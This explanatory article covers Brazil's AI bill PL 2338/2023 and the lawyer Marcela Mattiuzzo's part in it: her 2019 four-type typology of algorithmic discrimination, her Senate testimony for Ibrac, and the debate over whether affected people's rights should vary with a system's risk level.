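# Marcela Mattiuzzo on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

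## Who Marcela Mattiuzzo is and how the bill came about

Marcela Mattiuzzo is a Brazilian lawyer who practises competition and data protection law in São Paulo. She also writes on algorithmic discrimination, legally relevant unequal treatment that results from an automated system's data, design or use. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) would regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended text on 10 December 2024.

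Mattiuzzo is connected to the bill through her scholarship and two appearances at Senate hearings, though she did not draft it. *Discriminação Algorítmica* (2019), a law review article she wrote with the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, examines how automated decisions come to discriminate. Mendes later led the Senate's drafting of the bill, which began more than two years after the article appeared. Mattiuzzo spoke at the hearings in 2022 and 2023 on behalf of Ibrac, the Brazilian Institute of Studies on Competition, Consumer Affairs and International Trade.

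### Her career and Ibrac

In 2015 and 2016 Mattiuzzo was adviser and chief of staff to the president of CADE, the federal authority that reviews mergers and investigates cartels. She mentions working on CADE's guidelines on leniency (lighter treatment for cartel members who confess), compliance, settlements and mergers between competitors in the biography she supplied for *Marcela Mattiuzzo* (2024), her entry in Chambers and Partners' directory of ranked lawyers. She was a visiting researcher at Yale Law School in 2016–2017, and in January 2017 she joined the law firm VMCA at its launch as the partner responsible for technology and data privacy. By the end of 2019, when her article with Mendes came out, she had a master's degree in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo.

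She still appears to be at VMCA, though the sources for this are undated. Chambers and Partners' *VMCA Advogados*, a profile written by the firm, lists her as one of four partners. Chambers' ranking of competition lawyers describes her as particularly active in investigations before CADE, her former employer. Competition Policy International's biography, *Marcela Mattiuzzo*, describes her as head of the firm's data protection area and a former commissioner on the council of a federal fund for the defence of collective rights. A directory profile, also titled *Marcela Mattiuzzo*, adds that she is working on a doctorate at the University of São Paulo (which she may have finished since), coordinates a research group there on competition and the digital economy, and teaches at IDP, a law school.

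Mattiuzzo was a *conselheira*, a member of the council, at Ibrac when she spoke to senators in October 2023. She told them that the institute had existed since December 1992 to promote research and debate on competition, international trade and consumer affairs. It has a stake in the bill because the second article lists free competition and consumer protection among the foundations, and the bill's duties fall on companies in every sector.

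### The earlier bills and the Commission of Jurists

Three bills on AI were already before Congress when the Senate decided to write its own text: PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. PL 21/2020, proposed by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had gone furthest, passing the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in 2021. It set out principles and broad aims for AI, with hardly any specific rules for reaching them. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, the bill treated regulation as the exception, left each economic sector to its own regulator, and put no specific obligations or penalties on the companies that build or use AI.

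Critics thought this worse than having no AI law at all, because other Brazilian laws already applied. The Center gives the example of IDEC, a consumer organisation that sued the operator of a São Paulo metro line under consumer law for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent. The company had to pay R$500,000. Academics and NGOs feared that a permissive AI law would weaken such protections. The Center also faults the Chamber for passing the bill without public hearings. That seems too harsh, because the chair of the Senate's experts said at their first meeting that the Chamber had held some hearings and that he wanted to draw on them.

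Those experts were the Commission of Jurists, which the president of the Senate created on 17 February 2022. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists 18 members, and Mattiuzzo is not among them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Mendes became rapporteur, the member who writes up the group's proposal. The commission had 120 days from its first meeting on 30 March to help prepare a substitute for the three pending bills. It could propose wording but not vote on a law, and a senator would have to turn its draft into a bill.

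The work took about four months longer than planned. The jurists heard more than 50 specialists in April and May 2022 and received over a hundred written contributions, then split into five groups to write the chapters. They approved the final report on 1 December. Civil society groups welcomed the openness but criticised the membership, which they said lacked racial and regional diversity. In May 2023 Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023.

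### The original text and the idea of regulating by risk

Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023) had three main parts. The first sorted AI systems by risk and required every provider to assess its system before release. It banned a short list of uses as an "excessive risk", including universal social scoring by the state. It classed another 14 purposes, including hiring, credit rating and medical diagnosis, as high-risk. Companies could pursue these if they kept documentation and automatic logs, tested for reliability and bias, and carried out an algorithmic impact assessment. The second part gave people affected by a system's output the right to know beforehand that they were dealing with an AI system, to have its output explained, and not to be discriminated against. In more serious cases, they could also contest a decision and ask for human review. The third part provided for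 a supervisory authority, designated by the executive branch, that could issue regulations, reclassify a system, suspend its operation and impose fines of up to R$50 million per infringement. For companies, fines were also capped at 2% of their Brazilian turnover.

Lawyers call the sorting in the first part risk-based regulation, meaning that the duties grow with the harm that a particular use of a system could do. The same technology can therefore fall under very different rules. A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one stored template. The owner set it up herself, and if the match fails she types a code. A police camera over a public square compares everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. The passersby did not agree to this, and a false match can end in an arrest. The law scholars Mendes and Kira report in *The road to regulation of artificial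 intelligence* (2023) that 90% of the people whom Brazilian police arrested through face recognition in 2019 were Black. That figure does not measure how often the software was wrong, though they also write of numerous wrongful arrests.

Article 15 of the bill let police use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. Even then, it was limited to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding victims or missing people, and catching someone in the act. The jurists had discussed a complete ban but settled on these limits, which are in effect a moratorium until Congress passes the required law.

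It is unclear whether the phone counts as high-risk. The bill's high-risk list includes "biometric identification systems", but the bill doesn't define them or make an exception for systems that only verify that a person is who she claims to be. Engineers usually distinguish identification from verification, and by that distinction the phone would not be on the list, but a strict regulator could have read the term to include it. Regulating by risk therefore still requires someone to describe the uses precisely enough to tell them apart.

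Presenting the draft on 1 December 2022, Mendes said that the rights applied to anyone affected by a system, whatever its risk grade, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Some rights had their own threshold. The right to contest a decision, for instance, applied only to decisions with legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests. According to Mendes and Kira, this combination of graded duties and general rights sets the Brazilian bill apart from the European Union's AI Act. Ibrac, through Mattiuzzo, asked the Senate for changes on this point.

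### The CTIA and the Senate vote

In August 2023 the Senate set up the CTIA, a temporary committee on AI, to examine the jurists' proposal together with other AI bills. As senators, its members had more power than the jurists. They could rewrite the text, accept or reject amendments and recommend a final version, but only the full Senate could pass it. Carlos Viana chaired the committee and Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur. It was supposed to finish in 120 days but took almost sixteen months.

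The delay came partly from disagreement over what the law should contain. In November 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, proposed replacing the whole text. Mendes, who had led the drafting of the existing text, and Kira objected that the replacement dropped the chapters on rights and governance, as well as the impact assessments. Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 and invited suggestions. More hearings followed in July and September, and the committee put off its vote several times. Senators eventually filed nearly 200 amendments, of which Gomes accepted 27 in full and several dozen in part.

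The committee approved his version on 5 December 2024. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the party blocs had reached an agreement beforehand, and the bill went to the floor under an urgent procedure. The full Senate passed it five days later. The legislative record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators as voting against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Open opposition was therefore small, but the margin is unclear because the record doesn't give the number of votes in favour.

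In the same vote, the senators shelved seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020. That bill had started in the Chamber, so the deputies would have had the last word on any Senate changes. PL 2338 started in the Senate, so under article 65 of the Constitution the Chamber now reviews it, and if the deputies amend the text it goes back to the senators. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings by a special committee of the Chamber between May and September of that year.

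### Her record on the bill, and whose views it contains

Mattiuzzo's short record on the bill consists of scholarship that came before it and two hearings. The first was on 13 May 2022, when the Commission of Jurists closed its series of public hearings. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists her on Panel 12, which dealt with regulatory tools for innovation, such as codes of ethics, impact assessments and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules). PL 2338 did not exist yet, so she could not have commented on its wording. The second was the CTIA's hearing of 26 October 2023 on the central aspects of AI regulation. She was the first speaker, with up to ten minutes, and could now discuss the bill itself. Both hearings took place more than a year before the Senate settled on its final text.

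She represented Ibrac on both occasions and said so explicitly in the second. In that transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she thanks the senators for the chance to speak "em nome do Ibrac" (on Ibrac's behalf) and introduces her central requests with "o Ibrac entende" (Ibrac's understanding is). Her testimony is therefore direct evidence of Ibrac's position in 2022 and 2023, but not necessarily of her own. She may have kept to herself stronger views that her colleagues did not share, or argued for something on which she had no firm opinion.

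The testimony is weaker evidence of Mattiuzzo's own position than of Ibrac's, but it is still some evidence. She sat on the institute's council and may well have helped form the position she presented, and she could presumably have let someone else speak if she disagreed with it. The best check is her 2019 article with Mendes, which she signed in her own name. If the testimony repeats an argument from that article, it is reasonable to treat the argument as hers, or at least as one she shares with Mendes. A request that appears only in the testimony, such as a change to a particular part of the bill, is safer to credit to Ibrac alone.

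The same caution applies to the written contributions on PL 2338 that Ibrac later sent to the committee. The chair announced them at the meeting of 24 April 2024. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna* (2024), credit the institute without naming an author, so Mattiuzzo may have written some of them or none.

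## How algorithms discriminate, in her account

Mattiuzzo wrote about discrimination mainly in two works from 2019, her March master's dissertation and the later article with Mendes. The article's central claim is that a system can discriminate even when its data and statistics are correct.

### Judging people by their group

Mendes and Mattiuzzo start with the score, a number that forecasts how a person will behave. A lender cannot observe whether a stranger will repay, so it uses a proxy, something observable that tends to go with repayment, such as her address. Automated scoring can discriminate, although it at first looked like a way around the prejudices of human staff. A programmer who thinks women make poor mechanical engineers can build that belief into the system. The data may produce the same result even if the programmer has no such belief, because most mechanical engineers on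 record are men, so gender looks like a useful predictor.

They draw on the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to explain what is wrong with judging someone by her group. He separates generalisations that have statistical support, such as "Bulldogs have bad hips", from those that have none, such as "People born under Aries are impulsive". The bulldog statement has support even if most bulldogs have healthy hips, because hip trouble is more common among them than among other dogs. No legal system could do without group judgments. A minimum voting age excludes some 15-year-olds who would vote responsibly, and a speed limit binds drivers who could safely go faster. This is a difficulty for people who believe everyone deserves to be treated as an individual, and who therefore tend to call both kinds of generalisation prejudiced when they are about human beings.

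Economists have a related idea, statistical discrimination, which the article traces to Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps. An employer with no dislike of women may still prefer men because he expects women, on average, to put family before work more often. He knows nothing about the particular woman applying, and relies on the generalisation instead of finding out. In economic theory the only question is whether this is rational, but lawyers also have to ask whether it is fair.

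Mendes and Mattiuzzo also distinguish between endogenous and exogenous differences between groups. A difference is endogenous if the discrimination helps to produce it. If employers hire fewer women because they expect them to stay at home, more women do stay at home, which confirms the next employer's expectation. A difference is exogenous if the discrimination has no such effect. Young men pay more than young women for car insurance because they have more accidents, but the higher premium doesn't cause those accidents.

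Their definition of algorithmic discrimination covers classifications that rest on bad statistics, and also sound classifications that treat a person only as a member of a group. The second half is so broad that, taken literally, it would include a voting age if a computer applied it. They narrow it by writing that a statistically sound classification can be unfair in some cases, and they offer four types to help identify those cases.

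### The four types

Mattiuzzo doesn't assign a remedy to each type. The remedies below come from her general discussion, existing law or the original bill.

Discrimination by statistical error happens when the engineers or data scientists who build a system make mistakes, such as collecting data incorrectly or writing code that omits or miscounts some of it. The article's example is credit reporting in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that between 10% and 21% of reports contained errors, depending on the kind of error. The remedy is to correct the data or the code. The LGPD already lets people correct their data, and the 2023 bill would also have let them contest results that came from statistically unreliable methods.

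In discrimination by generalisation, the data are right and the model works as it should, but the person is unusual for her group. Mendes and Mattiuzzo give the example of a loan applicant who lives in a neighbourhood associated with poverty. A model that uses only her address will classify her as poor whatever she earns. She needs someone to look at her own circumstances, and the bill would have let her contest an inference that took too little account of them.

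Discrimination by the use of sensitive information occurs when a system relies on legally protected data or proxies for it. For example, a credit score might take religion into account, which Brazil's law on credit-history registers, the *Lei do Cadastro Positivo*, forbids. Mendes and Mattiuzzo also require that the difference between the groups be endogenous, or that the classification single out a group with a history of discrimination. They do not regard higher car insurance premiums for young men as discriminatory, because neither condition is met. This kind of discrimination harms the whole group, including people who fit the statistical pattern. Reviewing individual cases would help only those who don't fit it, so the natural remedy is to ban the use of the information.

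The remaining type is discrimination that limits the exercise of a right. German credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who had asked to see their scores. The lower scores may have been statistically accurate, since people who check often might well default more. But the law gave people the right to check, and the bureaus penalized them for using it. German legislators responded with a rule that a person's use of her data protection rights could not count against her. Article 21 of Brazil's LGPD contains a similar rule.

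This type of discrimination goes beyond data protection. In a footnote, the authors discuss Schauer's view that charging young men more for health insurance is harder to defend than charging them more for car insurance, because higher health premiums affect their access to health care. The authors look for a close link between the information and the right, and for a serious effect on the right, but they don't specify how serious it must be.

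### An invented example: the refused district

Discrimination by generalisation is the hardest type to accept as discrimination, because nobody has made a mistake. In an invented example, 1,000 residents of a district apply for a loan, and 120 of them, or 12%, would default. The lender knows only their addresses. It earns R$100 on each loan that is repaid and loses R$1,000 on each default. Lending to everyone would bring in R$88,000 and cost R$120,000, so the lender refuses them all. The 12% figure is correct and refusing everyone avoids a loss, but the complaint is that the lender has turned away 880 people who would have repaid.

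Now suppose that proof of income would divide the applicants into 700 people, of whom 35 would default, and 300 people, of whom 85 would. Lending only to the 700 would earn R$66,500 from those who repay and lose R$35,000 to defaults, for a profit of R$31,500. If checking incomes costs less than R$31.50 per applicant, the lender would profit from assessing people individually, so the blanket refusal hurts the lender as well as the residents.

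If checking costs more than that, refusing everyone remains the profitable choice. The 665 reliable borrowers among the 700 can still object that they are losing a loan because of their neighbours' defaults and the cost of checking individual applications. A right to individual review makes the lender bear part of that cost. Whether the lender should bear it is a judgment about fairness, which the 12% figure cannot settle.

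Even with the income check, 215 people in the riskier group who would have repaid are still refused a loan. Mendes and Mattiuzzo accept that any prediction based on probability will misjudge someone. The practical question is therefore how much individual attention the law should require before a refusal, and they do not propose a standard.

### What law can do about it

The article's subtitle refers to the "legal basis", but the text contains very little Brazilian law. Apart from the statute on credit registers, it mentions the LGPD only in passing, as a reason to expect more debate in Brazil. The bibliography lists works on consumer contracts and on constitutional rights between private parties that the text never cites, so the authors may have cut a legal section before publication.

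Mattiuzzo makes her legal argument in her dissertation, *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019), where she observes that few laws dealt specifically with automated systems and that lawyers disputed how far general laws applied. A victim's most basic protection is the constitutional right to equality. People usually invoke constitutional rights against the state, but many of the lenders and employers that use scoring are private companies. She therefore examines whether fundamental rights also bind private parties (what lawyers call horizontal effect). Her supervisor, Virgílio Afonso da Silva, had written a book on the subject.

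She then compares ordinary legislation in the United States, Germany and Brazil, and considers how Brazilian rules would apply to an unemployment policy in Poland and to credit scoring in Brazil. Her subtitle, *The Challenge of Unveiling Inequality in Brazil*, points to the difficulty that people must know a system has treated them unequally before they can enforce a right to equality.

The article recounts the case of Eric Loomis, which shows how this happens. COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high-risk, and a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years. His lawyers appealed because they had no access to the assessment, which was confidential. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge had not relied on COMPAS alone.

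The obvious response is to make companies and courts disclose how their systems work. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale favour this for credit scores, and would ideally open the scoring logic to public inspection. Joshua Kroll and his co-authors object that disclosure may help people cheat the system, and that even experts often cannot verify software from its code unless the designers planned for it. Other critics prefer audits, in which an outsider tests the system and examines the results. Cass Sunstein and his co-authors are more hopeful. They think that, with the right safeguards, discrimination should be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, because investigators can test an algorithm in ways that would not be useful with a person. In the invented district, for instance, they could resubmit an application with a different address and see whether the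 result changed.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo do not choose between disclosure and audits, but they want people to remain responsible throughout, whatever the solution. Companies should train designers in ethics, recruit diverse teams and test a system's effects before using it on real cases. When someone challenges a decision, the reviewer should understand the system and have the power to change the outcome. A review that only confirms the computer's answer would satisfy a formal right without helping anyone. Ideally, the review would also lead to a repair if the same error was likely to recur.

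The dissertation closes with an agenda for Brazil, addressed to experts, legislators and policymakers, for encouraging innovation in algorithms while taking account of their potential to discriminate. Mattiuzzo was therefore already trying to reconcile these concerns before she spoke for Ibrac. The dissertation, which came months before the article, also proposes a typology built around statistics. The four types are therefore probably largely her own work, although Mendes shares credit for the published version.

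### Where the typology falls short

The types overlap, most awkwardly on race in Brazil. If most residents of the refused district are Black, their address works as a proxy for race, so the refusal is both a generalisation and a use of sensitive information. It may also be endogenous, since a district without credit could stay poor and its residents could keep defaulting. The choice of label affects the remedy. An income check would get a loan for a well-paid resident, but most of the district's poorer residents would still be refused.

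The typology still works despite the overlap, because a decision can be wrong for two reasons at once. A more serious problem is that the article gives no test for when an ordinary variable has become a proxy. In a country where race affects where people live, study and work, almost any fact about an applicant will carry some information about her race. A lender cannot ignore all these facts, so a court would need some way to decide which were too closely tied to race to use.

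The article's definition can cover race, since it includes proxies and groups with a history of discrimination, but its treatment of race is thin. The authors' examples of the classic grounds of discrimination are nationality, gender, age and sexual identity. They mention race mostly through foreign material, including an American study in which white job applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black ones. They also warn that face recognition trained only on white people would work poorly on Black faces, but use this to argue for diverse engineering teams. In their scheme, this failure would presumably count as statistical error, a category defined without regard to who bears the errors.

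Race has since become central to the Brazilian debate. Silva and Silva (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil*, treat racial discrimination in AI as an established fact in Brazil, and point to press reports of harm from content moderation, platform work and face recognition in public spaces. Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto (2024), in *Discriminação Algorítmica no Brasil*, reviewed 36 legal publications and found that about 69% cited at least one case of algorithmic racism. Brazilian scholars still relied heavily on an American example, COMPAS, which was among the most frequently cited cases.

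Sainz and colleagues found no agreed classification of algorithmic discrimination and called the one by Mendes and Mattiuzzo innovative. They adopted its four types and extended them to cover systems that discriminate by ignoring sensitive information needed for a fair result. For example, a lender that deletes race from its records cannot easily check whether it refuses Black applicants more often.

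They also wrote that the types differ mainly in their causes. That is true of statistical error, but "limiting the exercise of a right" describes an effect, which could have several causes. When they counted the cases in the literature, they sorted them by the victims' characteristics, such as race, gender or disability, rather than by the four types. The typology is better for explaining how a particular decision went wrong than for measuring who suffers from such decisions.

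### The bill's definitions and Mendes's role

The original bill defines discrimination from the victims' perspective. Article 4 of the text that Senado Federal published covers any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that has the purpose or effect of denying people equal enjoyment of their rights because of personal characteristics such as race, gender, disability, geographic origin or socioeconomic class. An apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it can disadvantage a particular group, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate aim or justification.

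The refused district fits the second definition well. An address appears neutral, but using it disadvantages poor residents, and Black residents too if they are the majority. Article 12 of the bill would have banned systems that could cause such discrimination, but allowed differences in treatment with a demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate justification. The lender would cite its 12% default rate. The residents could answer that a cheap income check would have served the same purpose, and they would not have to show that the lender had used race or meant to exclude anyone.

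In other cases the article's concept is wider than the bill's. If a credit bureau confuses two customers who have the same name, Mendes and Mattiuzzo would call the result discrimination by statistical error. The bill's definition would not apply, because the mistake has nothing to do with the victim's membership of a group. It probably would not cover the Germans who lost points for checking their scores either. The bill still dealt with some of these problems through other rights, such as the right to correct data.

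Mendes co-wrote the article and was rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists, and so is the obvious link between the two texts. However, the explanatory memorandum in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) does not mention the article. It attributes the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had given the status of a constitutional amendment, and describes racism as a central part of the country's structural inequality.

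The bill most closely resembles the article in the right to contest inferences, where the bill's references to unreliable statistics and neglected individuality match two of the four types. Mendes may have brought these ideas to the draft, but they were not unique to the article, which drew on Schauer and the German jurist Gabriele Britz, and 17 other jurists also worked on the draft. The resemblance therefore does not prove that the article influenced the bill.

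## Her testimony to the Senate in 2022 and 2023

In May 2022 Mattiuzzo told the Commission of Jurists, on Ibrac's behalf, that the burden of an AI law should grow with the risk. She testified again in October 2023, when the jurists' draft was before the CTIA, and said the draft followed this principle for companies' duties but not for people's rights. This criticism, the most specific in her testimony, is only partly right.

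### May 2022: choosing the tools

The bills then before the Senate covered every sector of the economy. Mattiuzzo thought it unreasonable to burden all the systems under such a law equally, because they might have little in common except that they use AI. She compared a system that picks advertisements for a website with one that uses face recognition to look for criminal suspects. In her view, at least a rough assessment of risk should come before the choice of a regulatory tool. She also preferred tools that regulators could adjust in dialogue with companies, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and Congress would have to legislate again.

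Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Mattiuzzo's comments on the individual tools. Codes of conduct give developers minimum standards, usually without legal force. Each field can write its own, which helps because a program that diagnoses disease raises different problems from one that finds faults in a retailer's distribution network. But a voluntary code works only if companies take it seriously. Mattiuzzo suggested that a regulator could encourage them to do so by announcing that it would consider compliance when deciding on penalties.

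An impact assessment is a document in which a company sets out the risks and benefits of its system and how it will reduce the risks. It saves public money, since the company has to supply information that a regulator would struggle to obtain. It is also expensive to prepare, so Mattiuzzo wanted a criterion for deciding which systems needed one.

Mattiuzzo said that Brazil's central bank and its securities and insurance regulators already used sandboxes, but that one for AI would be harder to design because AI systems vary so much. The regulator would have to decide what a trial was meant to find out, perhaps with help from the authority for that sector. Bruno Magrani, who spoke for an association of financial technology companies, was more sceptical because he thought the procedure for selecting participants could itself discourage innovation. He preferred the central bank's practice of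 leaving very small institutions alone and adding requirements as the risk increases.

Mattiuzzo warned that the work on these tools would be largely wasted without effective enforcement. She said companies would need to deal with a body, or a group of bodies, with technical skill and legal power. She also wanted a debate on national AI policy alongside the law, and mentioned that American plans covered areas from immigration to industrial policy.

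Estela Aranha, one of the jurists, questioned whether regulation had really held European technology back, and brought up patents. Mattiuzzo replied that, as far as she knew, Europe trailed China and the United States in reports on AI patents. She said this might partly explain why Europe was trying to use the size of its consumer market to set rules for the rest of the world. She concluded only that every government was trying to strike a balance, not that Brazil should regulate less.

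The original bill contained all the tools she had discussed. Article 13 required a preliminary risk assessment of every system, and Article 22 required a full impact assessment only for high-risk ones, which is the kind of threshold she had asked for. Under Article 30, companies could write codes of good practice, and the authority would consider voluntary adherence when setting penalties. Articles 38 to 41 allowed sandboxes, although participants remained liable for harm to others. Experimental environments stayed in the bill after the original draft, and CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, welcomed them in a later text.

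The close match is poor evidence that she influenced the jurists, because PL 21/2020 already mentioned sandboxes, impact analyses and self-regulation by sector. The law professor Carlos Affonso had pointed this out just before she spoke.

### October 2023: strategy and law

Mattiuzzo began the second hearing by returning to the last point of her first speech. Brazil had an official AI strategy, but she said it still needed concrete plans, especially for industrial policy and technological development. By her account, other governments had worked on strategy before regulation or at the same time. Canada had started in 2017 and South Korea in 2019, the European Union's coordinated plan dated from 2018, and the United States had published a report in 2021, before its legal debate really began.

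These dates don't show that acting in this order gave governments better laws. The stronger reason for having a strategy is that it affects which rules make sense. If Brazil wanted its own companies to develop diagnostic software, for example, it might combine strict testing duties with public money for the tests. If it expected to import the software, it would care more about getting documentation from foreign suppliers. Article 32 of the original bill left much of this for later by making the future supervisory authority responsible for promoting the drafting and updating of the strategy.

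She then described two views of what an AI law should contain. The first is that a country without a clear strategy should limit its law to principles and aims, as PL 21/2020 largely did. The second, which PL 2338 took, is that the country should create specific rights and duties now, because these will guide how the technology develops. Ibrac did not tell the senators which to choose, but asked that any rights and duties they created fit the country's broader aims. Mattiuzzo admitted that this would be difficult while those aims were still vague.

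### Why she linked rights to discrimination

Mattiuzzo said that regulating by risk made complete sense for a law that covered every sector, but she questioned how this approach fitted with the new rights. She believed that no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI. Aranha, by then an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, partly disagreed. She said that the EU's AI Act did not contain such rights, but that European data protection law already gave people several of them, including human review, and that Brazilians lacked an equivalent set.

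Mattiuzzo saw the risk of discrimination as the main justification for the rights, and she traced that risk to the way these systems recognise patterns. ChatGPT, for example, can tell Portuguese from German because it has learned from examples of both. In their article, she and Mendes had already warned about face recognition trained on white faces. She told the senators that such systems may mistake one Black person for another or fail to detect a person at all.

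Besides racial discrimination, which people already know to look for, Mattiuzzo was concerned about patterns that nobody would think to look for. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she described a well-known chart comparing the number of people who drowned after falling into a swimming pool with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in, from 1999 to 2009. The two curves are almost identical, but only by coincidence, which statisticians call a spurious correlation. A person sees at once that the films have nothing to do with the drownings. A computer system may treat the correlation as meaningful, so someone has to train it to tell relevant information from irrelevant.

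Such coincidences are common when a system searches through enough data. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 facts about its customers that have no connection with repayment, and keeps any fact whose apparent link to repayment would arise by chance one time in 20. It will end up with about 50 useless predictors. One of them might be a phone number ending in 7. If the lender then refuses loans to people with such numbers, they are denied something important for no good reason, and they are unlikely to guess what they have in common.

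This would be discrimination by statistical error in the typology from her 2019 article, so her explanation of the danger is probably her own view as well as Ibrac's. The bill's definition of discrimination was a poor fit for such errors, and a refused customer would therefore have done better to contest the inference under Article 9.

### Did every system carry the same rights?

Mattiuzzo's main criticism was that the bill gave people affected by an AI system the same rights whatever the system's level of risk, and offered no guidance on adapting them. Article 5 listed the rights, and Article 6 let people enforce them individually or collectively, before the authorities or in court. Articles 7 to 12 set the conditions.

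| Article | What an affected person could demand | When |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Information before using the system, including what it does, who operates it and what its use could mean for her | Always |
| 8 | A free explanation of a decision, prediction or recommendation | Always, on request |
| 9 | A chance to contest the result and have it reviewed | If it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on her interests |
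| 10 | Human intervention or review | Same threshold as Article 9, with other safeguards if human review was provably impossible |
| 11 | Significant human involvement and a final decision by a human | If the impact was irreversible or hard to reverse, or there could be a risk to life or physical integrity |
| 12 | Fair and equal treatment, without discrimination | Always, though justified differences in treatment were lawful |

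Her criticism is literally correct, because none of these articles mentions a system's risk level. But the bill did adjust several rights according to how serious the result was. Someone shown a shoe advertisement could ask why the system had chosen it, but could not normally contest the choice or insist that a human review it, as someone refused a loan by a bank's system could.

According to the explanatory memorandum that the Senado Federal published with the bill, this was deliberate. Information and transparency were basic rights wherever people dealt with a machine, and stronger rights applied when the effects were serious. The bill therefore gave some guidance. The drafters graded the rights by the effect on the person, but graded most of the companies' duties by the type of system. Grading rights by effect has an advantage, because a supposedly low-risk system can occasionally do someone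 serious harm, and a high-risk one also produces trivial results.

Her criticism is much stronger for Articles 7 and 8. The memorandum names content recommendation and targeted advertising among the everyday effects of AI, so the drafters meant the bill to cover these systems. A shop with five million customers would receive 5,000 requests if one customer in a thousand asked why it had recommended a product. It would have 15 days to answer each, or 30 in complex cases. Each answer would have to include the system's logic, the data and their source, and the criteria applied to that customer. The bill did not provide for a shorter answer for harmless recommendations. Article 32 allowed the authority to regulate how people exercised their rights and to set different requirements for small companies and startups, but until it did, companies would have had to guess how much detail was enough.

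Even Article 9 left some doubt about its threshold. It limited the right to contest to results with serious effects, then added that the right "also" covered results based on discriminatory or unreasonable inferences. This could mean that people could contest results based on such inferences however small the effect, or it could be an example of what they could contest once the effect was serious. Clearer wording would have addressed part of Ibrac's complaint without taking any right away.

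### The case for giving everyone the same basic rights

Aranha answered Mattiuzzo directly at the hearing, saying that rights are general and do not depend on a system's risk level. She argued that the responsibility of whoever uses the system should vary with its impact. She gave the example of a worker whose pay and dismissal depend on an algorithm, and said he must be able to find out how much he will earn for a job. As one of the jurists, Aranha was defending a text she had helped to write, but she also accepted that transparency would mean different things in different systems.

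Another reason to keep basic rights separate from risk levels is that providers classified their own systems. If people's rights had depended on the classification, a company could have reduced those rights by underestimating the risk. The authority could reclassify a system, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong. Complaints are an obvious way to learn this, but people can complain about a system only if they know it exists.

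Mattiuzzo's own example supports this argument. Nobody can predict every spurious correlation a system will find, so a provider may classify the system as low-risk in good faith and discover the problem only later. Her 2019 dissertation had also stressed how hard it is to uncover unequal treatment. An explanation is one of the few ways a refused customer could learn about the phone number.

Consumer and digital rights groups later took up the same cause. Idec (2024), the consumer organisation that had sued the metro operator, asked for transparency, information and explanations for systems at every level of risk. *Rol de Direitos* (2025), by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, calls the list of rights non-negotiable and says that people need a guaranteed minimum. But the coalition also favours grading the rights, which suggests that grading is compatible with a guaranteed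 minimum.

Mattiuzzo wanted guidance on adapting the rights for low-risk systems. She had not asked the senators to abolish any of them, and she did not propose any wording. One solution could be to give everyone a short notice and a simple explanation, and require more detail as the possible harm increases. This would address her objection about cost while preserving the minimum that Aranha and the coalition wanted. Varying Article 12 by risk would be harder to justify, since a low-risk system should not be free to discriminate.

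### Rollo, Rodrigues and the seat belt

Other speakers disagreed more sharply about how much law Brazil needed. Adriana Rollo, of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, wanted a flexible law based mainly on principles. She argued that consumer, civil and data protection law already offered remedies, and that the bill's strict liability rules would hurt small companies. She also thought the bill's high-risk category was far too broad. For example, one Brazilian startup had developed software that reads medical reports so that women with breast cancer can start treatment sooner. Rollo said the software carried no risk, yet the bill would treat it as high-risk because it was used in health care. That was an exaggeration, since a patient could wait longer if the software misread her report, but Rollo was right that the sector in which a system is used is a crude measure of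 its danger.

Fernanda Rodrigues, of the research institute Iris, thought principles were not enough. She supported regulation by risk, provided that the assessment of risk started from Brazilian conditions, above all racism. She wanted to ban predictive policing and the use of face recognition for public security, and to require audits and impact assessments that were more than a checklist. Iris belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, whose *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argues that developers must take active responsibility from the design stage to avoid perpetuating structural discrimination.

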